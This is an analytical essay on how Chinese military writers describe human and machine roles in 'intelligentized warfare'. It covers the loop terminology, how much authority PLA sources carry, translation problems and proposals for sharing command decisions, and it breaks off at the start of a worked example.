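# Human and machine roles in Chinese military writing on intelligentized warfare

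## What is intelligentized warfare, and what do in, on and out of the loop mean?

Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the Chinese term for warfare based on artificial intelligence, networks and autonomous systems. Chinese officers and defence researchers expect it to follow informatized warfare (信息化战争), in which information networks, sensors and precision weapons decide the outcome. The term is used mainly in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, and in the academies and research institutes around it. Much of what people there publish on the subject concerns which combat decisions should stay with a person and which a machine may take. They describe the possible arrangements in phrases familiar from Western debates, placing the human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop.

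A few institutions recur in this literature. The Central Military Commission (CMC) is the supreme command of the PLA and is chaired by Xi Jinping, who is also the party's general secretary. The Academy of Military Sciences, directly under the CMC, researches strategy and doctrine. Iida (2020), in *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*, a Japanese study of how the PLA sees military AI, calls the academy the PLA's think tank. Bresnick (2024) writes in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that the PLA told the academy to combine emerging technologies with new ways of fighting as part of the past decade's military reforms. The National Defense University in Beijing educates senior officers and publishes its own strategy textbooks. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha trains military engineers and scientists and does research in fields including computing and unmanned systems. Officers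 from the academy and both universities also write for *PLA Daily* (解放军报), the official newspaper of the armed forces.

### Mechanized, informatized, intelligentized

Chinese planners divide the PLA's modernization into mechanization (机械化), informatization (信息化) and intelligentization (智能化). Bresnick describes these phases as successive but often overlapping. Xu Qiliang, then a vice chairman of the CMC, dated them in a November 2020 newspaper article. *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines*, an issue of the Chinese policy newsletter Pekingnology, translates the article. According to Xu, mechanization was the main goal from the 1950s, and from the 1990s the PLA set out to build an informatized army that could win informatized wars. Under Xi, the leadership added intelligentization. Xu wrote that mechanization is the base, informatization leads, and intelligentization sets the direction.

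Mechanization means engines, armour, ships and aircraft. In Iida's summary, the 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* (战略学), the Academy of Military Sciences' strategy textbook, describes war as consisting of matter, energy and information, and says mechanized war used matter and energy to destroy people and equipment. Informatization shifts the emphasis to information, through better command and control, precision strikes, and operations in space, in cyberspace and across the electromagnetic spectrum. Intelligentization adds software that interprets the information and acts on it to a degree that Chinese writers disagree about.

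Whether that makes a new form of war (战争形态) or only a better version of the last one depends on the test. An essayist in PLA Daily (2019) proposed that a form of war has three components: the technology of the equipment, the organization of the forces and the way they fight. In this account, changes in equipment are decisive and lead to changes in the other two, and a new form exists once all three have changed in kind. The essayist counted four forms so far (cold weapons, firearms, mechanized, informatized) and judged that war was moving into the advanced stage of the informatized form, with intelligent features increasingly visible.

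Two civilian scholars, Jia and Wang (2020), examine how AI affects the form of war in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, but they do not announce a fifth form. They argue that AI makes single units more capable and uncrewed ones cheaper, favours decentralized networks in campaigns and battles, and speeds up the combat cycle. In their view, the result is informatized war with intelligent units in it. They regard current AI as a tool that processes data by explicit rules, which probably explains some of their caution.

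Actual wars mix the phases. A *PLA Daily* essay of December 2020, also translated by Pekingnology, cited Syria, where pickup trucks and homemade rockets were used alongside stealth aircraft and cruise missiles. The PLA's own development is uneven. On 26 November 2020 the defence ministry announced that the PLA had basically achieved mechanization, some seventy years after the process started. That same month Wu Zhizhong, a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences, wrote that intelligent development had only just begun and that the PLA's mechanization and informatization were still insufficient. He added that China's technological gap was smaller than in earlier, Western-led military revolutions. This hope of catching up appears in much of the literature.

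### The official milestones

In his speech to the 2017 party congress, Xi called on the PLA to speed up intelligentization, according to Bresnick. The term "intelligentized warfare" appeared in an official document in July 2019, in the State Council Information Office's defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*. The official English version says intelligent warfare "is on the horizon". The Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai reports that observers regard this as the first official use, and NIDS, a research institute of Japan's defence ministry, took the phrase as a hint that Beijing recognized a new form of war. The Chinese wording (初现端倪) is tentative, meaning that the first signs are beginning to show.

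Translators disagree about the other half of the white paper's sentence. Dahm, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, argued in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the Chinese text describes an evolution *within* informatized war. The version in the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* has war evolving "towards informatized warfare". The Chinese preposition (向) means "towards", which supports the Jamestown version. But Dahm's larger point still holds, because several of the PLA writers he surveyed do treat intelligentized war as a highly evolved form of informatized war.

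The party took up the language in 2020. Xi spoke of intelligentization at a Politburo study session that July, and in October the Central Committee, at its fifth plenum, wrote it into the proposal for the 2021–2025 five-year plan. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translates the phrase as "accelerate integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization". "Integrated" means that the PLA should work on all three at once, without waiting until one is complete. The plenum also set a goal for 2027, the PLA's centenary. Some foreign media concluded that Beijing had moved the date for full military modernization forward from 2035, which an analyst at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called a misinterpretation.

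The proposal for the 2026–2030 plan, also translated by CSET, repeats the three-part formula and adds more specific tasks: speeding up the development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces" and of means to counter them, and building an "intelligentized military system".

Xi returned to that system on 30 July 2026, at a Politburo study session held just before the PLA's anniversary. He asked for more military use of unmanned intelligent technology and for further work on the network information system, so as to "gradually establish an intelligent military system", in the English of Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese account, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调 强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026), uses the verb "strengthen" (加强) for military use and says the system is to be established "step by step" (逐步). A Chilean news report, Cooperativa's *Xi Jinping instó al Ejército chino a acelerar uso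 militar* (2026), instead has him urging the army to accelerate. Xi named combat capability as the test of progress and asked for realistic trials. The leadership did not specify in any of these milestone passages, from 2019 to 2026, which decisions a commander must keep.

### A goal without an official definition

Toyo Keizai notes that no Chinese law or white paper defines intelligentized warfare, the kind of war the leadership is preparing for. Bresnick writes that the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for such a war, and he considers the vagueness deliberate.

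Toyo Keizai treats as representative a definition by Li Minghai, a senior colonel and professor at the National Defense University. Li defines intelligentized warfare as integrated war on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and in the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive domains, where "cognitive" refers to the enemy's perception and judgement. It is based on an Internet of Things, a network that links sensors, vehicles and weapons, and armies fight it with intelligentized weapons and corresponding methods. The definition is partly circular, since it explains intelligentized war by intelligentized weapons, and it omits the division of labour between soldier and machine.

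Most writers do not try to define the term. Pollpeter and Kerrigan, in a 2021 study for the US research organization CNA, surveyed 52 Chinese articles from October 2017 to December 2020. The typical author described a new stage of war based on AI and autonomy, in which every military application uses AI and human and machine intelligence are combined. The PLA's strategic guideline lagged behind this literature. Chai and Hsieh (2024), in *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰*, a Taiwanese assessment of Chinese military AI, still described a change in the guideline from "winning informatized wars" to "winning intelligentized wars" as a future possibility.

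### The OODA loop

Chinese authors who write about speed usually use the OODA loop, an idea from the US Air Force officer John Boyd. Boyd described combat as a repeating cycle of observing what is happening, orienting (working out what it means), deciding and acting. Each action changes the situation, so the side that completes the cycle faster forces its opponent to respond to a situation that has already passed.

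An essayist in PLA Daily (2021) gave a series of figures for how far the cycle has shrunk:

| War | Length of the OODA cycle |
|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | about 3 days |
| Kosovo, 1999 | about 3 hours |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | near real time |

The series probably mixes different things. Three days fits the planning cycle of a whole air campaign, whereas the last entry refers to armed drones that find and strike a target themselves. The trend is still plausible, and the essayist drew the usual conclusion that a commander who relies on experience alone is now too slow. Many of Dahm's authors likewise see decision-making as the bottleneck. Because people still make the decisions, some writers expect them to drop out of that step. Another essayist, in PLA Daily (2020), listed this prospect among the dangers of military AI.

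### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" in the three phrases is the same kind of cycle inside a weapon system, which senses, chooses a target and fires. The phrases describe a person's position in relation to that cycle.

If a warship's radar detects an anti-ship missile flying just above the waves 30 kilometres away, and the missile travels at 300 metres a second, the crew has about 100 seconds before it hits.

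With a human **in the loop** (人在环内, also 人在回路), the machine acts only after a person approves the step. The ship's computer tracks the missile, classifies it as hostile and proposes an interceptor, but an officer must press a button to launch it. If the officer needs 15 seconds to check the screen and approve, that is more than fast enough against one missile. Approving launches against eight missiles one after another takes 120 seconds, and the missiles arrive before the officer finishes.

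With a human **on the loop** (人在环上), the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. The computer now launches interceptors on its own at anything that meets its criteria for a hostile missile. The officer watches and can stop an engagement, for instance after noticing that one of the tracks is a friendly aircraft. Launches no longer need approval, so eight missiles don't create more requests than the officer can handle. But the officer has only seconds to spot a mistake, and the engagement goes ahead unless the officer stops it.

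With a human **out of the loop** (人在环外), no person approves or supervises the step. The crew has switched the system to automatic and nobody is monitoring the individual engagements, or the supervisor has lost the connection to it. The computer fires at the friendly aircraft too if the aircraft meets its criteria. Engineers wrote those criteria and a commander turned the system on, but they have no part in this particular shot.

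The boundaries between these categories are blurry in practice. An officer who approves every proposal without looking at it is formally in the loop but contributes little. A supervisor with two seconds to object is nominally on the loop but effectively out of it. A person's actual role therefore depends largely on how much time they have and what they can see, which the three terms don't cover.

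The terms also describe a weapon's individual functions more accurately than the weapon as a whole. A drone that hunts for air-defence radars, for example, might steer itself around terrain and bad weather unsupervised, so the human is out of the loop for navigation. It might identify and rank radars while an operator watches the list and removes the wrong ones, which puts the human on the loop for target choice. If it then fires only after the operator confirms, the human is in the loop for firing. Calling this drone highly autonomous would be partly right, and so would saying that it remains under human control. If only the last setting changed, so that the drone fired unless someone objected, the moral and legal picture would change a great deal, even though the drone would look and fly the same.

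Chinese texts sometimes divide human control more finely than in, on and out of the loop. The *PLA Daily* essay of December 2020 called for unmanned platforms to progress gradually from direct human operation through human assistance and human authorization to full autonomy and then machine self-adaptation. Human authorization corresponds roughly to a person in the loop. The human role also varies with the level of command. Most authors in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey kept people in command of strategy but left them only limited control over machines in tactical combat.

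## Who writes this literature, and how much authority does it carry?

Most people in China who write about commanders and machines are uniformed researchers and teachers at the Academy of Military Sciences, the National Defense University, the service academies and the command colleges. They publish under their own names. Engineers at state arms companies and academics at civilian universities also write on the subject. None of these articles are binding on the PLA, though foreign readers sometimes forget this when they come across a striking sentence.

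### A ranking by authority

Authority here means how far a text obliges anyone in the PLA to act. The types of text rank roughly in the following order, though a text by a very senior author can rank higher than usual.

| Kind of text | Who issues it | What a reader can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Operational regulations and orders | Central Military Commission and its departments | Binding rules, but outsiders cannot read them |
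| Xi's speeches, party plans, defence white papers | The party leadership and the State Council | Goals and priorities, with little on human roles |
| *Science of Military Strategy* | Academy of Military Sciences or National Defense University | What strategists advise or teach |
| *China Military Science* | Academy of Military Sciences | Debate among specialists |
| Signed essays in *PLA Daily* | Individual officers, after editors' review | Views that the editors accept in print |
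| Engineering journals | Laboratories, academies, arms companies | What engineers study and sometimes build |
| State television | China Central Television | That a piece of equipment exists |

The regulations would settle most arguments about human control if they were public. In November 2020 the CMC issued a trial outline for joint operations, meaning operations by several services together. State media announced the outline and described its purpose, but the CMC kept the text secret. If a PLA rule requires an officer to confirm each strike by an uncrewed aircraft, or lets a ship's defences fire by themselves, it is probably in a document like this one. The lack of a published rule is therefore weak evidence that no rule exists.

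Xi's speeches, the five-year plans and the white papers carry the leadership's authority, and officers have to take them seriously. But these texts are short and general, and they leave the commander's role open. The State Council Information Office also writes the white papers partly for foreign governments. Sources with less authority give more detail, and the essayists who discuss the commander's role at length cannot commit the PLA to anything.

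*China Military Science* (中国军事科学), the academy's journal, publishes longer arguments for specialists. In April 2016 it published a summary of a workshop on AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. The participants came from the academy, the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology, so the summary is good evidence that all three institutions took the subject seriously, but weaker evidence that they agreed about it.

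Editors at *PLA Daily* check signed essays against military and party positions before publishing them, according to the translator's notes to Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), an essay on artificial general intelligence, or AI on a par with human intelligence. The newspaper went on public sale in 1987, and its readers are mainly serving personnel. Editorial review keeps essays within acceptable opinion, but the range on this subject is fairly wide, and essayists in the paper disagree about how far machines will replace people.

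Authors also differ in standing. Hu Xiaofeng held the rank of major general, teaches at the National Defense University and designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Xi signed the order for one of Hu's military awards. The translator of Hu's *PLA Daily* essay on AGI concludes that when he writes about the subject there, "it is not futurism". Hu's standing is a good reason to read the essay closely, but it doesn't make the essay policy. The translator found no visible follow-up to the essay's main concerns in later PLA writing.

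Foreign headlines often blur the difference between *PLA Daily* and its contributors. In April 2026, Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, in the *South China Morning Post*, reported on a commentary about the US-Israeli campaign against Iran. Its headline ends with "PLA Daily says", which could describe either a commentary in the newspaper's own name or one by a single officer, though the former would carry more weight.

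Engineering journals have almost no authority on doctrine, but they can be the best public evidence on technology. They also need careful reading. Morris, Gao and Wei (2025), in *PLA Watch #6*, a newsletter from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, list three papers from June 2025. One, from the Naval Submarine Academy, a naval unit and a shipbuilding institute, reviews American uncrewed submarines using open information from the internet. Another, by three authors at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy, reviews research on robots that learn through a body and forecasts its military uses. The third, from a civilian university in Anhui and several military units, proposes a method for evaluating intelligent equipment. None of the abstracts reports a trial of a Chinese weapon.

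China Central Television shows parades, exercises and new equipment. Its footage is decent evidence that a machine exists and worked at least once on camera, but poor evidence for a narrator's claim that drones chose their own targets, because viewers cannot see whether someone off screen sent the command.

### Two books with one title

*Science of Military Strategy* is the title of two separate series, and writers often cite it without saying which one they mean. The Academy of Military Sciences published editions in 1987, 2001 and 2013. The National Defense University published its own in 1999, 2015 and 2020, with a revision in 2017.

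The academy develops strategy for the CMC, while the university teaches. An academy edition is therefore closer to the people who draft strategy, and foreign analysts usually give it more weight. A university edition shows what senior officers learn in class.

The academy's 2013 edition carries more authority, but it predates AlphaGo and Xi's 2017 call for intelligentization. The university's 2020 edition is recent enough to cover human and machine roles but carries less authority.

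Doctrine normally means approved guidance on how forces fight, and a university textbook does not have that status. Four years after the 2020 university edition appeared, Bresnick still found no official PLA guidance on concepts for intelligentized war. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, nonetheless reads the edition as "a decisive doctrinal turn" that codifies AI and autonomy in Chinese strategy, and draws consequences for American and Japanese defence planning.

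The book's content also fits Mayer's reading badly, at least on uncrewed systems. Morris and colleagues found only a brief reference to drones in the 2020 edition, mostly as tools for deception and camouflage. If the university had codified a way of fighting with autonomous machines, one would expect more about them. The edition does support a smaller claim, that intelligentization has entered the teaching of senior officers. In *Battlefield Singularity*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Kania (2017) had already reported, based on conversations with PLA academics, that some instructors were starting to bring it in.

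### What the outside surveys sampled

Foreign researchers who want more than single quotations collect texts in bulk, and their choice of texts shapes what they find.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, searched Chinese media for "military intelligentization" and "intelligent warfare". Their search covered the period from 18 October 2017, the day Xi used the first term in his party congress report, to 1 December 2020. They coded 52 articles from six outlets by theme. *PLA Daily* supplied 69 per cent of the articles, *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper, supplied 9 per cent, and the other four outlets supplied between 4 and 8 per cent each. Authors from the Academy of Military Sciences wrote over a quarter of the articles.

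This is a good sample of what the official press published in the three years after Xi's call. It begins on the day of the call, so it cannot show what changed in response. The search terms also select authors who had adopted the official vocabulary, so they would miss an officer who wrote about drones or command without using either phrase, perhaps because he thought little of the terms.

The 52 articles do not represent 52 independent opinions. *China Youth Daily* supplied 4 per cent of the sample, or two articles, and both of the paper's articles in the study's notes are by Li Dapeng. When Pollpeter and Kerrigan report that "most" writers hold a view, they are describing a set of newspaper articles, which cannot show what share of the officer corps agrees. They also warn that these outlets are not research publications and that the articles may not match the technology the PLA is developing.

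For CSET, Bresnick used academic journals instead. He worked from a copy of records in CNKI, China's main database of academic journals, taken on 30 March 2023. A keyword search and a review of titles and abstracts left 130 relevant articles from 2020 to 2022. He read them all, then focused on the 59 that discuss obstacles to developing or fielding military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of these, engineers and researchers in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. The remaining 11 came from authors with no stated affiliation or from other companies and ministries.

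The journals are probably more candid than the newspapers because specialists write in them for other specialists. Bresnick thinks these specialists are unlikely to deliberately misdescribe technology to one another. However, he picked his 59 articles, 45 per cent of the 130, because they discuss problems. They can therefore show which problems Chinese experts see, but not how worried the experts are overall.

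Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick counted an author's recommendation as evidence of a perceived weakness. An engineer's call for better sensors, for example, counted as a worry about sensors. The inference is reasonable in a system where people criticize by recommending, though he must sometimes have mistaken ambition for criticism. He also notes that many authors have no access to secret programmes or no permission to discuss them, and he does not claim that any of them has influence. Self-censorship, and censors who remove whole publications, may also distort the sample.

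Later surveys are larger. RAND (2026) analysed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 PLA-affiliated journals, together with senior officers' public statements. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviewed over 370 *PLA Daily* articles. The RAND sample is the better guide to recent specialist discussion, and Takagi's is the better guide to what *PLA Daily* prints.

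A contributor to War on the Rocks, a US website on strategy, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The search found 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025 insisting that a human commander makes the final decision when forces use AI. Articles related to AI rose from 967 to 2,513 between the same years. If the second group includes all of the first, the first group's share grew only from just under 5 per cent to about 6 per cent, while its raw count grew 3.4-fold. A search this large removes the suspicion that a researcher picked convenient essays, but it measures how often the newspaper repeats a message and gives little evidence of whether commanders act on it.

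Ben Noon and Chris Bassler give the plainest caution about this literature, calling the theorists' writings "not authoritative" in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, published by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a US defence think tank. They still find the writings useful as a glimpse of possible PLA thinking, which seems about right. But their article doesn't quite keep to this caution. Most of it reports what "theorists" or "strategists" believe, but on psychological warfare they write that "the PLA plans to employ all available tools" to weaken an enemy's will. They describe no sample and cite no plan, so readers can't check how they moved from theorists' views to the PLA's plans.

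### How one officer's forecast became a ministry statement

The best-known sentence in this field concerns a coming "singularity" on the battlefield, the point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions. *The Singularity Warfare* (Bariiev, 2025), a preprint from the University of Warsaw, quotes a long passage about this singularity and attributes it to a 2016 statement by the Chinese Ministry of Defence.

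Bariiev's own footnote contradicts this. It cites an article by Chen Hanghui on China Military Online, a PLA news website, dated 18 March 2016, and describes Chen as affiliated with the Nanjing Army Command College. The same reference appears as endnote 91 in Kania's 2017 report. The two notes have the same English title and the same description of Chen, and both omit the closing quotation mark from the Chinese title. Bariiev cites Kania in his next footnote, so he probably took the reference from her.

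Kania wrote in 2017 that "certain PLA thinkers" anticipated a singularity, and noted elsewhere in the report that the PLA's leaders did not necessarily hold unified views. But the three endnotes to the sentences that describe the idea, numbers 91 to 93, all lead to Chen's article. Her source for the idea, which was attributed to a government ministry in 2025, was therefore one man at an army college.

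Bariiev doesn't explain why he named the ministry. One possible reason is that Chinese official websites republish one another's material. Kania's notes, for example, cite a January 2016 *PLA Daily* article by a National Defense University professor at an address on the defence ministry's website, where a reader could easily mistake the professor's opinion for the ministry's. In any case, the ministry mainly handles military diplomacy and public information, while the CMC commands the forces.

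Pollpeter and Kerrigan seem to have had the same problem. Their notes credit two essays to *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal, which is not among their six outlets. Both links go to *Qiushi*'s website, where they also found essays from *PLA Daily* and *Study Times*, so the notes probably name the host and not the original publisher. One of their references for the claim that machines are precise and people creative is mistakenly to a 1998 book chapter on Chinese emigrants by the historian Wang Gungwu.

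Chinese authors also make such mistakes about Western research. Rong and Hu credit Cornell University with wargames in which language models launched nuclear attacks. The researchers were at Stanford, Georgia Tech and other institutions, and Cornell only hosts the server where they posted their paper.

### Articles about other armies

*PLA Daily* published Tu, Song and Yang's *当无人机拥有“智慧大脑”后* ("When drones have a 'smart brain'") on 22 July 2026. The article describes drones that could lie in wait deep behind enemy lines, attack a valuable target without waiting for orders, and then assess the damage. The passage would look like an announcement of Chinese plans if quoted on its own.

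The newspaper's website files the article under 外军, "foreign militaries". Tu, Song and Yang begin with "according to foreign media" and describe an American attack drone, a Turkish swarm test, an Indian loitering weapon, and Russian and European projects, but no Chinese systems. Their description of independent strikes is a general account of where the technology could lead.

The article is still evidence of its authors' views, because they chose what to report and added their own opinions. They ask whether clear rules exist for giving algorithms control of more of the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to destroying it, and conclude that algorithms cannot replace people in the final decision. Writing about foreign forces may also let officers raise questions that would be awkward to ask about their own. A careful citation would credit these views to the three contributors and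 make no claim about what the PLA is building.

### Words that do not translate cleanly

The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* published a full English version on the online forum LessWrong in 2026. A partial translation had appeared that January on Red Dragon 1949, a specialist blog. The translator reports that it contained errors but does not list them, so their seriousness is unclear. The full version also has limits, because the translator used AI assistance and then edited the result. Only the Chinese text is a safe basis for an argument that relies on a particular sentence, but it can be hard to access, and a link to the printed issue containing the essay no longer works.

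The Chinese term for the essay's main subject, 通用人工智能, can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI. Rong and Hu use the Chinese term once and then switch to the English letters "AGI", which suggests they mean artificial general intelligence. In the afterword, the newspaper's Ye Chaoyang returns to the Chinese term, which makes the meaning ambiguous again. The translator faults an October 2025 Jamestown Foundation analysis for treating the Chinese term's use in policy documents as evidence that Beijing is pursuing AGI.

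智能化 is similarly ambiguous. The ending 化 works roughly like "-ize", so the word can name a process (the PLA is becoming more intelligent) or a quality (this weapon is intelligent). Kania chose "intelligentization" to match the established "informatization", but pointed out that "smart" is also possible and that Chinese authors use 智能化 for anything from an autonomous drone to a smart device. An "intelligentized munition" may therefore be a weapon that picks its own targets or a missile with a better seeker, and readers can tell which only from the technical description.

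The term 控制 ("control") matters most for questions about people and machines, because it leaves open who controls what. In 指挥控制 ("command and control"), commanders direct their forces. In engineering phrases such as 自主控制系统 ("autonomous control system"), which Tu, Song and Yang use throughout, the software controls the drone. A strategist may use the same word for keeping a war from escalating, and a diplomat may use it for human control over a weapon. When an English text reports that a Chinese author wants "stronger control", the author could mean any of these, and an engineer would mean giving the machine more to do.

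自主 is also confusing because it means "autonomous" when it describes a drone and "independent" or "home-grown" when it describes an industry. The common policy slogan 自主可控 calls for technology that China makes and controls itself, not autonomous weapons. Even 无人, "unmanned", can be misleading. Kania remarks that "uninhabited" would better convey that people still command the vehicle.

### Quoting the most alarming lines

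Vivid sentences are quoted more often than dull ones. In their opening paragraph, Noon and Bassler quote one author's prediction that Star Wars will "become a reality" and another's that the fantasies of "mythological fiction" will come true, without naming either author. Both quotations may be accurate, but a reader can't tell whether a general or a junior lecturer wrote them, or what the rest of each article argued.

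Many authors also repeat the prediction in Chen's singularity passage that people will fall behind, but fewer mention that human commanders keep ultimate decision-making authority in Kania's summary of the same article. In Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample, a minority of writers expect machines to replace people completely. Kania also cites a 2017 article by two Chinese authors, "Cool Thinking on Hot Artificial Intelligence", whose title is unlikely to attract attention abroad.

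A reader who wants reassurance can just as easily find 153 articles from 2025 in which writers insist on the commander's final authority, but those are no more binding on the PLA than Chen's forecast. The Center for China Analysis' *PLA Watch #1* (2025) covers new measures against leaks of military information. These may also make the remaining public texts less informative, because writers subject to them will presumably give fewer specifics and fall back on general statements.

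### Four questions for any quotation

1. Who wrote it? The name and post of the author matter more than the name of the website, and if a foreign article gives only "the PLA" or "Beijing", its footnotes may name the person.
2. Where did it first appear? An address on a ministry's or party journal's website may only show where somebody reposted it.
3. Whose forces is it about? The column heading and the first sentence usually settle this.
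4. Does the author predict, recommend or order? 将 normally marks a prediction ("will") and 应 a recommendation ("should"). 必须 ("must") sounds like an order, but in a signed essay it is still only advice. 要 can mean either "must" or "is going to", so a translator has to decide from the context.

Morris and colleagues summarize a June 2025 *PLA Daily* article about the PLA's own drones by Li Jian, Yao Zhihe and Huang Yonggang, whom they describe as PLA scholars. The three call for a systematic theory of uncrewed operations and warn that drones could become a liability without one. The article is therefore a recommendation, and it suggests that the three did not think the PLA had such a theory in mid-2025.

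## How would commanders and machines share decisions?

Chinese military writers who discuss command mostly want a commander and a computer system to work on decisions together. They generally call this human-machine hybrid intelligence (人机混合智能), which combines human judgement with machine computation. The software fuses sensor reports into a single picture, drafts plans and tests them in simulation. The commander sets the intent (what the operation must achieve and why), weighs the risks and chooses. The writers also use the terms "collaborative intelligence" (协同智能) and joint or collaborative decision-making. These terms do not define how much of the decision each side makes, and the proposals differ a good deal on that.

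### From staff officers to a "command brain"

Staff officers currently do most of the work that the software would take over. An essayist in PLA Daily (2023) described the skills they need. They start from the commander's key information requirements, the facts a commander must have before deciding, such as whether a bridge can carry tanks. They read terrain images, measure distances and heights on digital maps, sift intelligence, list the important targets and recommend a response. The commander then uses this material to make a decision (定下决心).

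Commanders already depend on other people to select the information they see. If software did the selecting, commanders would probably find the choices harder to question, because a staff officer can usually explain why they dropped a report.

Xu Chunlei, Yang Wenzhe and Hu Jianwen went further in *PLA Daily* in January 2020. Iida summarizes their argument in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, the 2022 English version of his Japanese study. In informatized war, command systems are external tools that collect, process and transmit information while the commander thinks. In intelligentized war, they expect a "command brain" (指挥大脑) to work as an extension of the human one, and joint decisions by human and machine to become the main method of command. It is unclear whose view would prevail if the two "brains" fused and then disagreed.

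Li Minghai of the National Defense University gave a clearer account in 2019, writing that people are better at creativity, flexibility and initiative, while machines are fast, precise and never tired. He therefore argued that people should make high-level decisions that need a degree of artistry and machines should process large amounts of data. This is the standard Chinese version of hybrid intelligence, but Li describes it as one of three kinds of "intelligentized decision". Another is the "cloud brain", a network hub that links scattered units, gathers their information, plays the central part in command and control, and reconfigures itself after a cyberattack. The last is the "neural network decision", in which an AI with deeper self-awareness makes strategic decisions without human involvement.

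Li made that last step conditional on further advances in neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. His prediction deserves little weight, since nobody knows how to build or test for the self-awareness he had in mind. But it shows that a writer can recommend sharing decisions with machines without assuming the arrangement is permanent.

Writing in *China National Defense Daily* in February 2019, Dong Jianmin made the usual argument that commanders on their own are too slow. According to Iida's summary, he proposed a support system that would prompt commanders, without being asked, to make decisions based on its latest analysis. The software would therefore also determine when a decision is needed, whereas in most armies the commander asks and the staff answers.

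### Different splits at different levels

The most specific proposal in Iida's survey comes from Yuan Yun, Gao Dongming and Zhang Yujun of the Academy of Military Sciences, published in *PLA Daily* in April 2019. They divide command into tactics (single engagements), campaigns (connected battles with a common aim) and strategy, and give AI a different share of the decisions at each level.

| Level | What AI could take over | What people keep |
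|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Selecting targets and permitting attacks, especially in air, missile and network defence | Direct command in politically sensitive cases, for special objectives or in complex surroundings |
| Campaign | Part of the authority over planning, assigning tasks, selecting targets and allocating resources | The remaining authority |
| Strategic | Support only | Command over personnel, when to start and end combat, weapons that can cause mass casualties, and the final decision |

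Only the campaign level is really hybrid here, since machines would command in much of tactical combat and would just advise on strategy. Yuan and colleagues described the transfer of tactical authority to machines as already accelerating. They also recommended the next step, which is to give intelligentized systems command authority in air defence and similar fights, where slow human reactions cause failures.

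This arrangement is weak where a tactical event has strategic effects. An air-defence battery with authority to fire might shoot down a foreign patrol aircraft that strayed off course. The engagement would last under a minute but could start a war, and Yuan and colleagues want people to decide when combat starts. Their exception for politically sensitive cases is presumably meant to prevent this. For it to work, someone must mark the airspace as sensitive beforehand, or the system must recognize sensitivity by itself. If an officer marks the airspace, a person still makes the decision, but does so hours or days before the shot and without knowing which aircraft will appear.

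### Which human decides

Dong thought that the vertical chain of command, in which orders pass from high command down through each level to the field, would not survive intelligentized war. Mayer attributes nearly the opposite view to the National Defense University's 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*. According to him, the book treats collaboration between people and machines as a way to gain a decision advantage, which means deciding better and sooner than the enemy. It accepts that operations need flexibility, but presents AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions, not to delegate them.

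The evidence for that last claim is thin. Mayer quotes no supporting passage from the textbook. He cites "Fravel, 2022", presumably the American political scientist M. Taylor Fravel, but his reference list has only a 2020 entry for Fravel, with the same web address as a paper by Gregory Allen. The claim may still be right, since a hierarchical army under one party has obvious reasons to want faster central command. But it is Mayer's reading, and he reports nothing from the textbook as specific as Yuan's division by level.

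The dispute matters because "human control" can mean control by a senior commander or a junior one. If software lets a theatre commander follow every company in real time, a person still approves each move, but the company commander has little left to decide. Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao warned against this in *辩证看待精确指挥* ("A dialectical view of precise command"), a *PLA Daily* essay of 21 June 2026. They accepted that technology lets a commander steer key units and key points closely, but wanted commanders to avoid getting stuck in local details and suppressing subordinates' initiative. They wrote that how much detail commanders control should depend on the mission, the complexity of the battlefield and their subordinates' ability.

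### Two articles in *China Military Science*

In August 2026 Bloomberg reported on two articles in *China Military Science*, and the Ukrainian news site InternetUA published a translation of its report. In one of the articles, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, argued that the PLA must collect and analyse enormous amounts of combat data so that commanders can see the situation in real time. He wanted algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decision-making in real time. He also wanted the PLA to work with machines to get ahead of an opponent in situational awareness, command decisions and psychological warfare, and he placed cognitive warfare, not physical combat, at the core of advanced combat power.

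In the other article, scholars from the Army Engineering University and NUDT proposed that the PLA strengthen human-machine decision-making, with algorithms and big data helping commanders process information and draw up plans.

The scholars' software helps a commander, whereas Zhu's, at least in the press summary, also makes decisions. This may be a real disagreement within one university, or it may come from the reporting, because the journalist's paraphrase, "automate decision-making," doesn't specify whether Zhu meant every decision or only routine ones, such as which gun fires at which target. Either way, a serving general has argued for automated decisions in the Academy of Military Sciences' own journal, though neither article shows that the PLA has adopted its proposals.

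### One decision worked through

Suppose a brigade has to cross a river and take a road junction before an enemy tank battalion gets there in about five hours. The figures in this example are invented.

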